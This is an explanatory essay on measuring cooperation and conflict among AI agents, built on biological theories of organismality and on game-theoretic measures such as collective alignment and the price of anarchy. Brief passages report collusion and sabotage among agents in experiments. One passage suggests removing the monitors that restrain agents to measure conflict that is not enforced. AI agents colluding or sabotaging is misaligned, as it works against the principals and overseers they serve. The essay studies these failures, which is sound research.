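# Measuring cooperation and internal conflict in groups of AI agents

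## What do cooperation and internal conflict mean in biology?

Biologists use the word organismality for the degree to which the parts of a living unit work together and do not work against each other. A mouse has a great deal of it, because nearly everything its cells do helps the mouse survive and breed. A flock of birds has little, because the birds compete for food and mates and hide behind one another from predators. In 2009, the evolutionary biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann made this property the definition of an organism. Their definition concerns what parts do to each other and doesn't specify what the parts are made of, so people can at least ask how much organismality a nonliving group has. They can ask this about groups of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for people by choosing one action after another, often in the same files or markets as other agents.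 Measuring cooperation and conflict among these agents is hard, and much of the difficulty already exists in biology.

### The organism as a cooperative group

Older definitions of the organism were checklists of traits, such as responding to stimuli, growing, and keeping a steady internal state (Díaz‐Muñoz, Boddy and colleagues, 2016, *Contextual organismality*). These checklists were useful for cataloguing things already accepted as organisms, but they did not explain where organisms come from. Each kind of organism began as a group of simpler units that once lived apart. Free-living bacteria moved into larger cells and became mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy, and single cells grouped together to become bodies. Biologists call these events the major transitions in evolution. In *Beyond society*, Queller and Strassmann (2009) define an organism by the end state of such a transition,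 as a group of parts with near-unanimous cooperation and almost no conflict.

"Cooperation" means more here than "interaction". In *Problems of multi-species organisms* (2016), Queller and Strassmann give the example of the malaria parasite, whose physiology meshes with its host's at many points. Few biologists would count the two as one organism, since each has evolved to thwart the other. An organism has adaptations (traits that natural selection has shaped to some use) that belong to the whole and are "not much disrupted by adaptations at lower levels", while the host and parasite together do not. In *Insect Societies as Divided Organisms* (2007), Strassmann and Queller point out that describing a whole as having a purpose is a metaphor, just as "natural selection" is a metaphor because there is no selector.

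Queller and Strassmann call their definition atheoretical. An observer decides whether a unit qualifies by looking at how its parts behave, and uses selection theory only afterwards, to explain how the unit got that way. This makes the definition seem applicable outside biology, but their 2016 wording asks for subunits that "have evolved to be" cooperative, which makes a history of selection part of the definition.

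The 2009 proposal also treats cooperation and conflict as two separate quantities rather than opposite ends of one scale. In *What is the meaning of 'one'?* (2009), Rice University's announcement of the paper, Strassmann explains that the opposite of high cooperation is the absence of cooperation. Two animals that ignore each other neither cooperate nor fight. Putting cooperation and conflict on separate axes gives a plane with four regions, which Queller and Strassmann name and illustrate with examples in their slides *What is an organism?*

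| | Less conflict | More conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **More cooperation** | Organisms: a mouse, a honeybee colony | Societies: a human city |
| **Less cooperation** | Simple groups: a clone of aphids, a cattle egret and its buffalo | Competitors: a lion and a gazelle |

A mouse is easy to classify as an organism. A honeybee colony takes more argument, and the best evidence is how it gathers food. A forager that has found a rich patch of flowers dances more when she returns, which recruits more followers. If the colony is short of nectar, the bees that process it crowd near the entrance and unload her quickly, which prompts her to dance even more. If nectar is coming in faster than they can handle, she waits a long time to be unloaded and switches to a different dance, which gets other workers to become processors. Strassmann and Queller remark that what each bee does would be of little use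 by itself. A city also depends on an enormous amount of cooperation, perhaps as much as a hive does, but it has much more conflict. Queller and Strassmann find it "far too full of conflicts" to be an organism.

Groups can reach the organism corner, where cooperation is high and conflict is low, from either neighbouring region. Honeybees began as a society and reduced conflict. *Volvox*, an alga that lives as a ball of cells, began as a simple group and increased cooperation. A single scale running from conflict to cooperation would not show this difference.

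The plane has no unit of measurement and no rule for choosing the parts. Its axes run from "less" to "more", and the dozens of species on it are placed by informed judgement, so the order of two cases may be meaningful but the distance between them is not. The choice of parts also affects where a case falls. The mouse shows little conflict when only its cells count as parts. The slides leave out conflict between genes, which is common. Some stretches of DNA copy themselves around the genome, harming the body, and others bias the production of eggs or sperm so that they are passed on more often. If genes count as the parts, the same mouse moves towards conflict.

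### What an organism can do without

If cooperation and conflict settle the matter, then a good many familiar traits of organisms are only common accompaniments. Queller and Strassmann's list of non-essential traits is long:

- physical contiguity, and indivisibility;
- clonality, or high relatedness among the parts;
- development from a single cell;
- genetic cotransmission, meaning that the parts' genes pass to the next generation together, over the short term or the long;
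- an early separation of the cells that will reproduce from those that will not;
- membership in one species.

They give counterexamples for most of these traits. Honeybees fly separately, lichens combine different species, and the bobtail squid houses light-producing bacteria that it does not inherit from its parents. They also count a mated pair of anglerfish, two unrelated animals, as an organism. They do not discard reproduction itself.

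Organisms made of different kinds of parts hold together for different reasons. Strassmann and Queller (2010), in *The social organism*, call an organism fraternal when its parts are alike and egalitarian when they are unlike. The cells of a body and the bees of a colony are fraternal. They are kin, so a part can give up reproduction altogether because its relatives pass on the genes they share. The parts can all do the same things, so the early advantage of joining is scale. A cell and its mitochondria are egalitarian. They benefit from division of labour from the start, because each does what the other cannot. They are not kin, so mutual dependence restrains conflict, and each must keep reproducing to remain part of the organism.

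That last requirement makes egalitarian organisms hard to form. Partnerships between species are very common, but few have become organisms. Queller and Strassmann's 2016 paper discusses *Cymothoa exigua*, a marine crustacean that destroys a fish's tongue, attaches itself to the stump, and was once thought to serve the fish as a replacement. The two do not reproduce together, and many of the crustaceans lose their host as it grows, so in theory each gains by taking what it can from the other. Theory could be wrong about a particular pair, so Queller and Strassmann also look at the harm to the fish, which in farmed stocks includes injured tissue, anaemia and stunted growth. They classify the pair as a host and a parasite on the basis of this harm, and use the lack of shared reproduction only to explain it.

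### Conflict that could happen and conflict that does

Biologists can define the difference between a reason for conflict and conflict itself exactly, using inclusive fitness. This is an organism's effect on the spread of its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives, with the relatives' offspring weighted by how closely related they are. For any trait of a group, such as the share of workers that lay eggs, each party has a value that would maximise its inclusive fitness. In *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, Bourke (2023) defines a potential conflict as a difference between these best values. The conflict becomes actual when the parties act on the difference, for example by fighting. Some biologists also speak of a conflict between body cells and reproductive cells, because a body has to divide its resources between staying alive and making eggs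 or sperm. Bourke calls this a trade-off instead, because the cells are genetically identical, apart from new mutations, and so the same division is best for both.

Worker honeybees show how far apart potential and actual conflict can be. A worker can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males, and she is more closely related to her own sons than to the sons of the queen or of other workers. She has something to gain by laying. If every worker did it, on the other hand, nobody would be left to work and the colony would die. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculate where the balance falls. Suppose that *e* workers lay eggs and *w* workers work. One more layer wins roughly a 1/*e* share of the colony's males for her own sons, and the loss of her labour costs the colony roughly 1/*w* of its output. Laying pays as long as

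(*r*ₛ − *r*ₘ)/*e* > (*r*_f + *r*ₘ)/*w*

where *r*ₛ, *r*_f and *r*ₘ are a worker's relatedness to her sons, her sisters and the average male in the colony. The two sides are equal when the laying share of the workforce, *e*/(*e* + *w*), reaches (*r*ₛ − *r*ₘ)/(*r*ₛ + *r*_f). In a large colony where nobody interferes, most males are workers' sons, and the expression shrinks to (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*), with *r* the relatedness among workers. If the queen mated once, *r* is 0.75 and 14% of workers should lay. A honeybee queen mates with about ten males, which lowers *r* to 0.3 and raises the predicted share to 54%.

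In honeybee colonies that have lost their queen, about 40% of workers lay eggs, compared with between 0.01 and 0.1% in colonies with a queen. Ratnieks and Wenseleers attribute the difference to policing: when a queen is present, workers seek out and kill eggs laid by other workers. The colony still loses the labour of a worker who lays, but her eggs seldom survive, so over many generations selection favours workers who do not lay. The comparison is imperfect because a queenless colony is also dying, with only a last batch of males to raise. However, a separate comparison of ten species also supports this explanation, since fewer workers lay in species where nestmates kill workers' eggs more effectively.

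Ignorance, like policing, can keep a potential conflict from becoming actual. Bourke gives the example of a colony whose queen has mated with several males. The colony contains both full sisters and half-sisters, and a worker would gain by favouring her full sisters when the colony rears new queens. Workers cannot tell the two apart, so they do not favour their full sisters.

Queller and Strassmann's conflict axis records actual conflict. They treat relatedness and mutual dependence, which indicate the potential for conflict, as explanations of behaviour rather than as part of the definition. A honeybee colony can therefore sit in the same corner as a mouse, although by the calculation above, half its workers would do better by laying eggs if the others let them. This choice is defensible because it keeps the axis tied to what an observer can see, but it makes a low reading ambiguous. The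 parts may have the same interests, or they may have different interests and be prevented from acting on them. In the second case, conflict stays low only as long as the obstacle is effective. Some Cape honeybee workers lay eggs that escape policing, possibly because the eggs smell like a queen's. In the stingless bee *Melipona*, queens and workers grow up in identical closed cells, so workers cannot control a larva's fate by rationing its food, as honeybee workers can. Up to 20% of the females develop into queens, but the colony needs only one or two a year, and the workers kill the rest.

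### A position that changes

Díaz‐Muñoz and colleagues object that giving each group a single place on the plane treats it as static, when many groups move. For example, when a honeybee colony is about to divide, it rears several new queens. The old queen leaves with much of the workforce, and the young queens fight to the death, with no cooperation among them. Once a single queen remains, the colony settles into the very high cooperation and low conflict it is known for. An observer who sampled the colony only during the fighting would place the potential queens among the competitors.

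Food supply determines whether the social amoeba *Dictyostelium* lives as single cells or as a group. While bacteria are plentiful, the cells hunt separately and compete. When they starve, they gather into a slug that crawls as one body and then grows into a stalk with spores on top. The stalk cells die, and the spores disperse. Queller and Strassmann's charts place *Dictyostelium* among the organisms, which is fair for the slug but wrong for the same cells a few days earlier. The slug also has internal conflict. Genetically mixed slugs, whose cells have more to compete over, travel less well, and the size of this effect varies with the environment, so researchers can measure how conflict affects the whole slug.

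A human body's position on the plane of cooperation and conflict hardly changes. Pregnancy and autoimmune disease raise the level of conflict inside it, but never enough for anyone to doubt that it is an organism. Díaz‐Muñoz and colleagues suggest defining an organism as a group that keeps its high cooperation and low conflict across widely different contexts. This test is more demanding than a single observation, and it requires someone to decide which contexts to try.

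In their discussion of cancer, a tumour begins with cells that stop cooperating with the rest of the body. As it grows, its cells may start cooperating with each other. They exchange signals, and a few can prompt the growth of blood vessels that feed the rest. Cooperation within the tumour then increases while conflict within the patient's body gets worse. A measurement of cooperation among a set of parts therefore means little unless we specify which whole the parts are supposed to serve.

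Díaz‐Muñoz and colleagues write that a common metric for cooperation and conflict "can prove elusive" across all forms of life, and that "Fitness is the only unifying currency across all these systems." They mention one way around this problem. Instead of measuring cooperation and conflict, Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen ask whether selection between groups overwhelms selection within them, which is also a question about fitness.

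### Agents, principals and the missing currency

An AI agent is a language model or other program that pursues a task by choosing actions over many steps. For example, it might search a set of files, edit one, run a test and then decide what to do about the result. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A collective is a set of agents that act in one setting and affect each other's results. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a collective of 1,000 agents that ran on a model from the AI company Anthropic and used a shared database. The agents reproduced a formal (computer-checkable) proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

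All of those agents worked for the same principal. Often there are several principals, whose interests may clash. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) offers a general model of several AI systems acting for several humans. It separates control, meaning whether an agent serves its own principal, from cooperation between the agents, and agents can fail at either. This separation has no close parallel in the beehive, because a worker does not act on anyone's instructions.

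Collectives also fail in different ways. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) has separate chapters for miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination is a bad joint result among agents with compatible goals, so it lowers the group's achievement without any conflict of interest. Collusion is closer to the tumour, because some parts cooperate at the expense of a larger whole. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with agents running on the company's own Claude models. It also observes that agents work together efficiently when one can use another as a tool, with a defined request and response, but struggle when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals. By that account, a collective's position depends on the setting, as it does for the amoebae.

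A thousand copies of one model are not a fraternal group, even though they are alike. Likeness restrains conflict among bees and body cells because relatives carry the same genes, and a gene spreads when its copies elsewhere reproduce. Two copies of a model that work for rival firms do not benefit in this way from each other's success. They may well behave similarly, and if both are pursuing the same contract, that similarity is a reason to expect a clash.

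The word "gain" is hard to apply to AI agents. In the theory of social evolution, as the philosopher Birch explains in *The ‘Cell State’ Revived?*, one individual cooperates with another when it raises the other's fitness, often while lowering its own. AI agents have no fitness to measure. A team comparing organisms with robots for the National Research Council's *Collective Behavior* (2015) met a related difficulty and used only the term "coordination", meaning local interactions that involve an exchange of information and a response. We can observe coordination in any system, but this definition leaves out whose interests an interaction serves, and we can't define a conflict axis without that.

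The egg-laying figure of 0.01 to 0.1% is a count of behaviour under enforcement, and an observer of AI agents can make similar counts, for instance of overwritten files or withheld messages. The 40% is a count without enforcement, and an experimenter can try to get one for agents by removing whatever monitors or restrains them. Ratnieks and Wenseleers derived the 54% from relatedness alone, and this lets them say that the workers' interests differ and that policing limits how far they act on the difference. Nothing comparable can be derived from the description of an AI agent, so any measure of conflict in a collective needs a substitute for fitness, such as the order in which an agent ranks possible outcomes, the score its task assigns, or the wishes of its principal. These can differ for the same agent, so a collective that looks free of conflict by one of them may not by another.

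## Do the agents want the same outcomes?

Game theory's nearest counterpart to fitness is utility, a number for how much an agent prefers one outcome to another. A game lists the actions open to each agent and gives every agent a utility for every combination of actions. Two agents agree completely if they rank all outcomes, and all gambles over outcomes, in the same order.

Most games involve a mix of shared and conflicting interests. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes a range from pure common interest, where whatever helps one agent helps the others, through mixed motives to pure conflict. It points out that pure conflict occurs almost only in two-player games, because a third player usually gives some pair a reason to cooperate. For example, if B loses whenever A gains, and C gains whenever B loses, then A and C gain together. A measure of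 goal agreement therefore has to allow for degrees and work for more than two agents.

### Four ways for delegation to fail

In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood give each principal one agent, which makes all the decisions. The agents have one set of utilities over the possible outcomes and the principals have another. If the principals do badly, the fault can lie in four places, and the paper defines a measure from 0 to 1 for each:

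- individual alignment is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's;
- individual capability is how near an agent comes to the best result open to it, given what the other agents do;
- collective alignment is how closely the agents' preferences match each other;
- collective capability is how far the agents get from the worst result that self-interest could leave them with towards the best total available.

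The "worst result" in the last measure is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions in which no agent could gain by changing only its own action.

Alignment is a property of the game, while capability depends on how the agents play it. Better planning can fix miscoordination, but not a difference in what the agents want. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood prove that any value of one measure can occur alongside any values of the other three, so a high score on one is no evidence about the rest. Because alignment doesn't depend on how the agents play, they measure it over every possible outcome, including outcomes that sensible agents would never bring about. In the biologists' terms, alignment concerns potential conflict, since agents can disagree about outcomes that don't happen.

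The difference between individual and collective alignment matters because agents that perfectly obey their principals can still produce bad outcomes for them. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two agents does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both betray than if neither does. Agents that share their principals' preferences exactly and never make mistakes will therefore both betray, and the principals can miss out on almost all the benefit available to them.

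### Two cars and two roads

The paper's running example has two driverless cars, each choosing between a motorway (A) and a beach road (B). A car gets 6 for taking A and 2 for taking B. If both take the same road, congestion reduces each car's score by 3 on A or 2 on B, so each gets 3 if both take A and 0 if both take B. If they split, the car on A gets 6 and the car on B gets 2.

The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so the calculation first removes their effect. It subtracts an agent's average utility from each of its utilities, then divides the results by their size, the square root of the sum of their squares. Each car's average is 2.75. Subtracting it leaves car 1 with 0.25, 3.25, −0.75 and −2.75, whose squares add up to 18.75, so their size *m* is 4.33.

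Next comes the group's welfare direction, μ. Add up all the agents' shifted utilities and divide by the sum of their sizes. The result ranks outcomes as an agent would if it cared only about the group's total. Finally, take each agent's distance from μ, weight it by the agent's share of the total size, and subtract the sum from 1:

CA = 1 − Σᵢ (*m*ᵢ / Σⱼ *m*ⱼ) · ‖μ − *u*ᵢ‖

Here CA is collective alignment and *u*ᵢ stands for agent *i*'s utilities after shifting and scaling. For the cars the numbers are:

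| Outcome | Payoffs (car 1, car 2) | Car 1, scaled | Car 2, scaled | μ | Car 1 minus μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on A | 3, 3 | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0 |
| Car 1 on A, car 2 on B | 6, 2 | 0.751 | −0.173 | 0.289 | 0.462 |
| Car 1 on B, car 2 on A | 2, 6 | −0.173 | 0.751 | 0.289 | −0.462 |
| Both on B | 0, 0 | −0.635 | −0.635 | −0.635 | 0 |

Each car's distance from μ is √(0.462² + 0.462²), or 0.653, so collective alignment (CA) is 1 − 0.653, or about 0.35. To get the ordinary correlation between the cars' utilities, ρ, we multiply the two cars' shifted utilities for each outcome, add the products, and divide by 18.75. The result is (0.0625 − 2.4375 − 2.4375 + 7.5625)/18.75, or about 0.15. For two agents of equal size, either number can be calculated from the other, because CA = 1 − √((1 − ρ)/2).

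The figure of 0.35 depends on using the mean and the square-root size, as Sourbut, Hammond and Wood do in their experiments. For a simpler worked example, they shift by the midpoint of the payoffs and take the largest remaining number as the size, which gives a collective alignment of 1/3. They prefer the first method because under the second, preferences that are not fully opposed can score as if they were. Scores are comparable only if they were computed in the same way.

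The passengers agree with each other more than their cars do. In the order of the table, their payoffs are (2, 3), (3, 3), (4, 6) and (3, 0). The first passenger likes the beach, so both passengers do best when car 1 takes the beach road and car 2 takes the motorway. The passengers' collective alignment, calculated the same way, is 0.625. But car 1's alignment with its passenger is only 0.24, compared with 0.90 for car 2. Each car prefers the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it, and the first passenger gets their worst outcome. The cars' conflict over the motorway is real, but giving car 1 its passenger's preferences would remove it. Someone who studied only the cars might try to negotiate a settlement instead.

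### A low score without any conflict

Suppose two agents have separate jobs, neither affects the other, and each gets 1 for finishing its own job and 0 for failing. Both can finish, yet their utilities have a correlation of zero and their collective alignment is 0.29, lower than that of two cars competing for a road. The formula counts the distance between caring only about one's own job and caring about the total as misalignment, even though that distance harms neither agent.

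The problem gets worse as the group grows. For *n* agents with unrelated utilities of equal size, collective alignment is 1 − √(1 − 1/*n*), which is 0.05 for ten agents and 0.0005 for a thousand. Agents whose gains and losses exactly cancel score 0, so a large group of unrelated agents scores almost the same as a group of directly opposed ones. These fall in different regions of Queller and Strassmann's plane, the first as simple groups and the second as competitors. Collective alignment cannot separate them this way because it is a single scale.

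The gap between ideal and maximal welfare, two quantities defined in the same paper, is closer to potential conflict as Bourke defines it. Ideal welfare is the average the agents would get if each could have its favourite outcome at once, and maximal welfare is the best average that any actual outcome provides. The gap is therefore how much the agents must give up, on average, because their favourite outcomes are incompatible. The cars have an ideal welfare of 6 and a maximal welfare of 4, so their gap is 2. The agents with separate jobs have no gap. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood prove that the gap can't exceed a limit proportional to 1 − CA, which is 2.83 for the cars with the measure of size used here. High collective alignment therefore guarantees a small gap, but low alignment doesn't mean the gap is large.

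Collective alignment also depends on how strong each agent's preferences are. If two agents have exactly opposite preferences and one agent's are three times as strong, the group's direction leans towards the stronger agent and the score is 0.25, rather than the 0 it would be if they were equally strong. This is reasonable if both agents' utilities are in dollars. But the paper concedes that the preferences of artificial agents come "with no guarantee of commensurability". Without an exchange rate between them, the weights in the formula are arbitrary. The paper suggests that instructions or market prices might provide one.

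### Other measures of the same games

The price of anarchy, an older and better-known measure, compares the worst Nash equilibrium with the best possible outcome. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) proposed it in *Worst-case equilibria* for systems in which selfish agents share a resource. In the cars' only equilibrium, both take the motorway, for a total payoff of 6. The best possible total is 8, so their price of anarchy is 0.75. When the total is a quantity to be minimized, such as delay, the ratio is at least 1. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, cautions that a bound on this ratio is meaningful only if the players reach an equilibrium, which they may not. He also shows that many known bounds still apply when they don't. For example, in networks where delay rises linearly with traffic, selfish routing produces at most 2.5 times the minimum total delay,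 and the same limit holds on average for players who only learn from experience to avoid regret.

The price of anarchy measures how much damage self-interest could do, not how much the agents disagree. For example, two agents might get 10 each if both use a new file format, 1 each if both use the old one, and nothing if they use different formats. They want the same outcomes, but both using the old format is an equilibrium, since neither gains by switching alone. That equilibrium yields a tenth of the best possible total, so the price of anarchy is 0.1. Conversely, when two agents divide a fixed sum, every outcome has the same total, so the price of anarchy is 1, the best possible value, even though their interests are directly opposed.

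Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, split a two-player game into a cooperative team game and a competitive zero-sum game that add up to the original. In the team game, both players receive the average of their two original payoffs. In the zero-sum game, one player receives half the difference between those payoffs and the other loses the same amount. This is the only such split. Each player's cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, is the highest payoff in the team game plus the amount that player can guarantee in the zero-sum game. In their example, two hot-dog vendors choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200, and split the customers if they choose the same place. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second $1. If they choose independently, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. The highest total is $680,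 with the first vendor earning $600 at the beach and the second $80 at the airport. The coco value is $440 for the first vendor and $240 for the second, so the first pays the second $160.

For the cars, the team part is 3, 4, 4, 0 and the competitive part is 0, 2, −2, 0 for car 1. Neither car can secure an advantage in the competitive part, so the coco value is 4 each. To reach it, the cars take different roads and the one on the motorway transfers 2 of its payoff to the other. The decomposition also explains the alignment score. The competitive part has a size of √8, or 2.83. Dividing this by a car's total size of 4.33 gives 0.653, which is exactly the amount by which the cars fall short of full alignment.

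The coco value itself is a proposed settlement. It assumes that players can make binding agreements and side payments, and that their utilities are measured in money. Agents with budgets might meet these conditions, but agents that edit shared files mostly don't. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) notes that the value is also defined only for two players, but *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) extends it to games with more players that unfold over time.

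A complete payoff table is infeasible for most real settings. *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (Orner, Maksimov and colleagues, 2024) uses simulations instead. Its method, shared interests correlation analysis (SICA), runs a game forward many times from its current position, with every agent following its usual policy, and records how well each one does. It then correlates the results for each pair of agents. In one position in Diplomacy, a board game of seven rival powers, the correlations indicated that Austria and Italy were enemies.

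SICA results depend on the agents' behaviour as well as their interests, as Orner and colleagues acknowledge. In the car example, the correlation changes with how often each car takes each road, even though the cars' preferences stay the same. It is 0.15 if each car picks a road by tossing a coin, as before, but −0.49 if each takes the motorway nine times in ten and 0.54 if each takes the beach road nine times in ten. If both cars always take the motorway, their payoffs never vary, so the correlation can't be computed. Shared luck can also mislead, since two agents that both fail when a server goes down will have correlated results without helping each other. A correlation is evidence of friendliness only where one agent's actions can affect the other's payoff.

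Preferences drop out entirely in the coopetition index. Aleandri and Dall'Aglio (2025), in *A Coopetition Index for Coalitions in Simple Games*, begin with what each subset of a group can achieve, *v*. For two agents *i* and *j* who might join a set of others, *T*, they compute

*v*(*T* with both) − *v*(*T* with *i*) − *v*(*T* with *j*) + *v*(*T*)

and average the result over the possible sets *T*. In a vote, where *v* is 1 for a winning group and 0 for a losing one, the expression is 1 if both agents are needed to win and −1 if either would do. For larger coalitions they average over the ways of cutting the coalition in two. Aleandri and Dall'Aglio (2025), in *Coopetitive Index*, extend the method to achievements that come in degrees. Dividing by what the coalition contributes as a whole puts the index between −1 and 1. A car with the roads to itself gets 6 and the two together get at most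 8, so their index is (8 − 6 − 6 + 0)/8, or −0.5.

The measures give different results in very simple cases. In the table, the gap is the difference between ideal and maximal welfare, divided by the distance from the agents' worst outcomes to their best.

| Case | Collective alignment | Gap | Price of anarchy | Coopetition index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars, two roads | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.75 | −0.5 |
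| Two agents with separate jobs | 0.29 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One bug that both agents want fixed and either can fix | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| One contract that only one agent can win | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |

The coopetition index is the same for the bug and the contract because in both cases one agent makes the other unnecessary. The agents are competing if each wants the prize for itself, but only redundant if they both want the job done. Copies of one model will often be interchangeable in this way, so a negative index for them is weak evidence about their goals. Only the gap ranks the four cases by conflict as most people would.

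It fails elsewhere, though, and so does collective alignment. In the traveller's dilemma, two travellers each claim compensation for identical lost luggage. Both receive the lower of the two claims, with a small bonus for whoever made it and a small penalty for the other. They agree almost entirely about which outcomes are good, but each gains by claiming slightly less than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to make the lowest claim allowed. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood show that as the number of possible claims grows, collective alignment approaches 1 while the loss at the equilibrium approaches everything that was available. The price of anarchy does measure this loss. No single number can measure both how much agents disagree and how much harm a small disagreement can do.

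### Where a language model's utilities would come from

Somebody wrote a payoff table for the cars. To find out which outcomes a language model prefers, we can look at its instructions, the preferences it states, and the choices it makes.

Instructions are the obvious source of information about what an agent wants, and experimenters can control how much agents agree by giving them opposed instructions. In ordinary use, instructions are seldom detailed enough to define a utility function. A request to fix a bug by Friday doesn't say how much delay is acceptable to avoid breaking a colleague's work, but a utility function has to include that tradeoff. Some systems ask a language model to estimate such numbers, such as how much the person would pay for a more convenient flight. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether these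 estimates are consistent with each other. They asked six models about flights, apartments and hotels, then looked for the single utility function that best fit each model's answers. Large inconsistencies remained in every domain. An agent that estimates its principal's wishes this way may therefore not be serving any one set of preferences, even if it faithfully follows the estimates.

Models' stated preferences look more consistent at first. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in one country or another. They fitted each model's answers with a Thurstonian model, which gives every outcome a fixed utility plus random noise. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94% of choices not used in the fitting.

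The remaining errors may be systematic rather than noise. If they were noise, the choices would satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Under this rule, if a model picks *i* over *j* at least half the time, and *j* over *k* at least half the time, it should pick *i* over *k* at least as often as the larger of those two rates. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests this rule on many pairings of models and datasets and finds violations too large to be chance in nearly all of them. One ranking can still predict most choices if most pairs are far apart on it, even if it is systematically wrong about the close ones. The close pairs may matter most for measuring conflict, because a change of wording or context could turn agreement on them into disagreement.

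Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether models act on the preferences they state. They had the same seven models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won a competition. The model had ranked that outcome high in half the cases and low in the other half. Judges who could not see the incentive preferred the piece written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to do better, since the pieces they wrote when told simply to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. They also did worse when success would fund something harmful. Writing quality is only one kind of behaviour, and Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which preferences did predict a model's refusals and its advice on donations. Even so, two agents whose stated rankings clash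 may never act against each other, in which case a low alignment score computed from those rankings would be a false alarm.

Preferences can also be measured through choices that have consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they chose. More capable models made fewer circular choices, such as preferring task A to B, B to C, and C to A. They also had stronger preferences, meaning that they chose the same task in a pair more reliably. Several models had a large bias towards options in a particular position, which the researchers had to remove statistically. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that results across this line of work vary with the prompt, model, model version and domain, and concludes that they don't establish a stable utility function.

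The link that Wang and colleagues found between capability and strength creates a problem for the collective alignment formula. When utilities are fitted to choices like these, their scale depends only on how consistent the choices are. Putting them into the formula unadjusted would give a more capable model more weight just for being more consistent, even if it had no more at stake.

A more basic difficulty is that agents with the same tastes can still clash when both want the same thing, as the two cars do. The 20 models largely agreed about which kinds of question they would rather answer, with a typical rank correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models. For professional tasks, the correlation was between 0.5 and 0.6. These figures measure similarity of tastes, not agreement on goals. The formula requires each agent's ranking of joint outcomes, including what happens to the other agent,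 and none of these experiments collected those rankings.

In the delegation paper, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood tried to estimate their four measures from samples of play in 100 random games of various sizes, and found alignment far easier to estimate than capability. An observer can estimate alignment by comparing payoffs over the outcomes in the sample. Estimating capability requires comparing those outcomes with better or worse ones the agents could have achieved, which may never occur if the agents' abilities are fixed. An observer who sees the agents only together, or only alone, also can't separate individual from collective capability. The researchers had to assume observations of both kinds and utilities that are never negative, and even then they obtained only upper limits.

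In all of these simulations, the observer can see the payoffs. With language models the observer can't, but capability is comparatively easy to measure, because anyone can run the agents alone and together and count the tasks they complete. Payoffs may therefore be harder to measure than capability, the reverse of the simulations. Whether a goal that exists only in an agent's instructions amounts to an interest is a separate question. For now, it is the only kind of goal an experimenter can write down in advance, and the experimenter still has to check that the agent acts on it.

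## Do the agents share and use what each of them knows?

Agents that want the same outcome can still fail to reach it if each knows something that the others need. Knowledge is easier to study than preferences, because an experimenter can decide what each agent knows at the start and then read every message it sends. Sharing can fail at several points. A honeybee forager may find flowers but not do the dance that directs other bees to them, she may dance for a patch that other bees have already emptied, or no bee may follow her. For AI agents, too, we have to measure separately whether an agent sends what it knows, whether the message is true and arrives in time, and whether the receiver acts on it.

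### Measures of sending and using

The clearest definitions come from research on emergent communication, in which agents learn to signal to each other from scratch. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) says that an agent shows positive signalling when its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and positive listening when a message it receives changes what it does.

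A common measure of signalling is speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message *m* and its own next action *a*:

SC = Σ *p*(*a*, *m*) · log [*p*(*a*, *m*) / (*p*(*a*) · *p*(*m*))]

If an agent takes each of two actions half the time and always announces the one it is about to take, its speaker consistency is 1 bit. It is 0 if the agent picks its messages at random. Computing the measure with observations instead of actions shows whether the agent reports what it has seen.

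Measuring listening in the same way, with the receiver's action in place of the sender's, can miss a great deal of it. Suppose one agent always announces its move truthfully and the other makes the best reply, in a game whose payoffs change every round. The second agent uses every message, but it scores 0 because, averaged over many rounds, it takes each action equally often after each message. Lowe and colleagues therefore use a measure called the causal influence of communication, which holds the game fixed, substitutes each possible message in turn, and records how far the receiver's choice of action shifts.

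The researchers then trained pairs of agents on small games with random payoffs and free messages. With two actions per agent, speaker consistency was 0.20, well above the level for random messages. It was still 0.20 when the researchers scrambled every message before delivery, so that the receiver could learn nothing from it. Changing the message made almost no difference to the receiver in 89% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games. The signalling was a side effect of the agents' design, in which the same layers of each agent's neural network produced both its actions and its messages. When the researchers gave messages a separate network, speaker consistency fell to 0.03.

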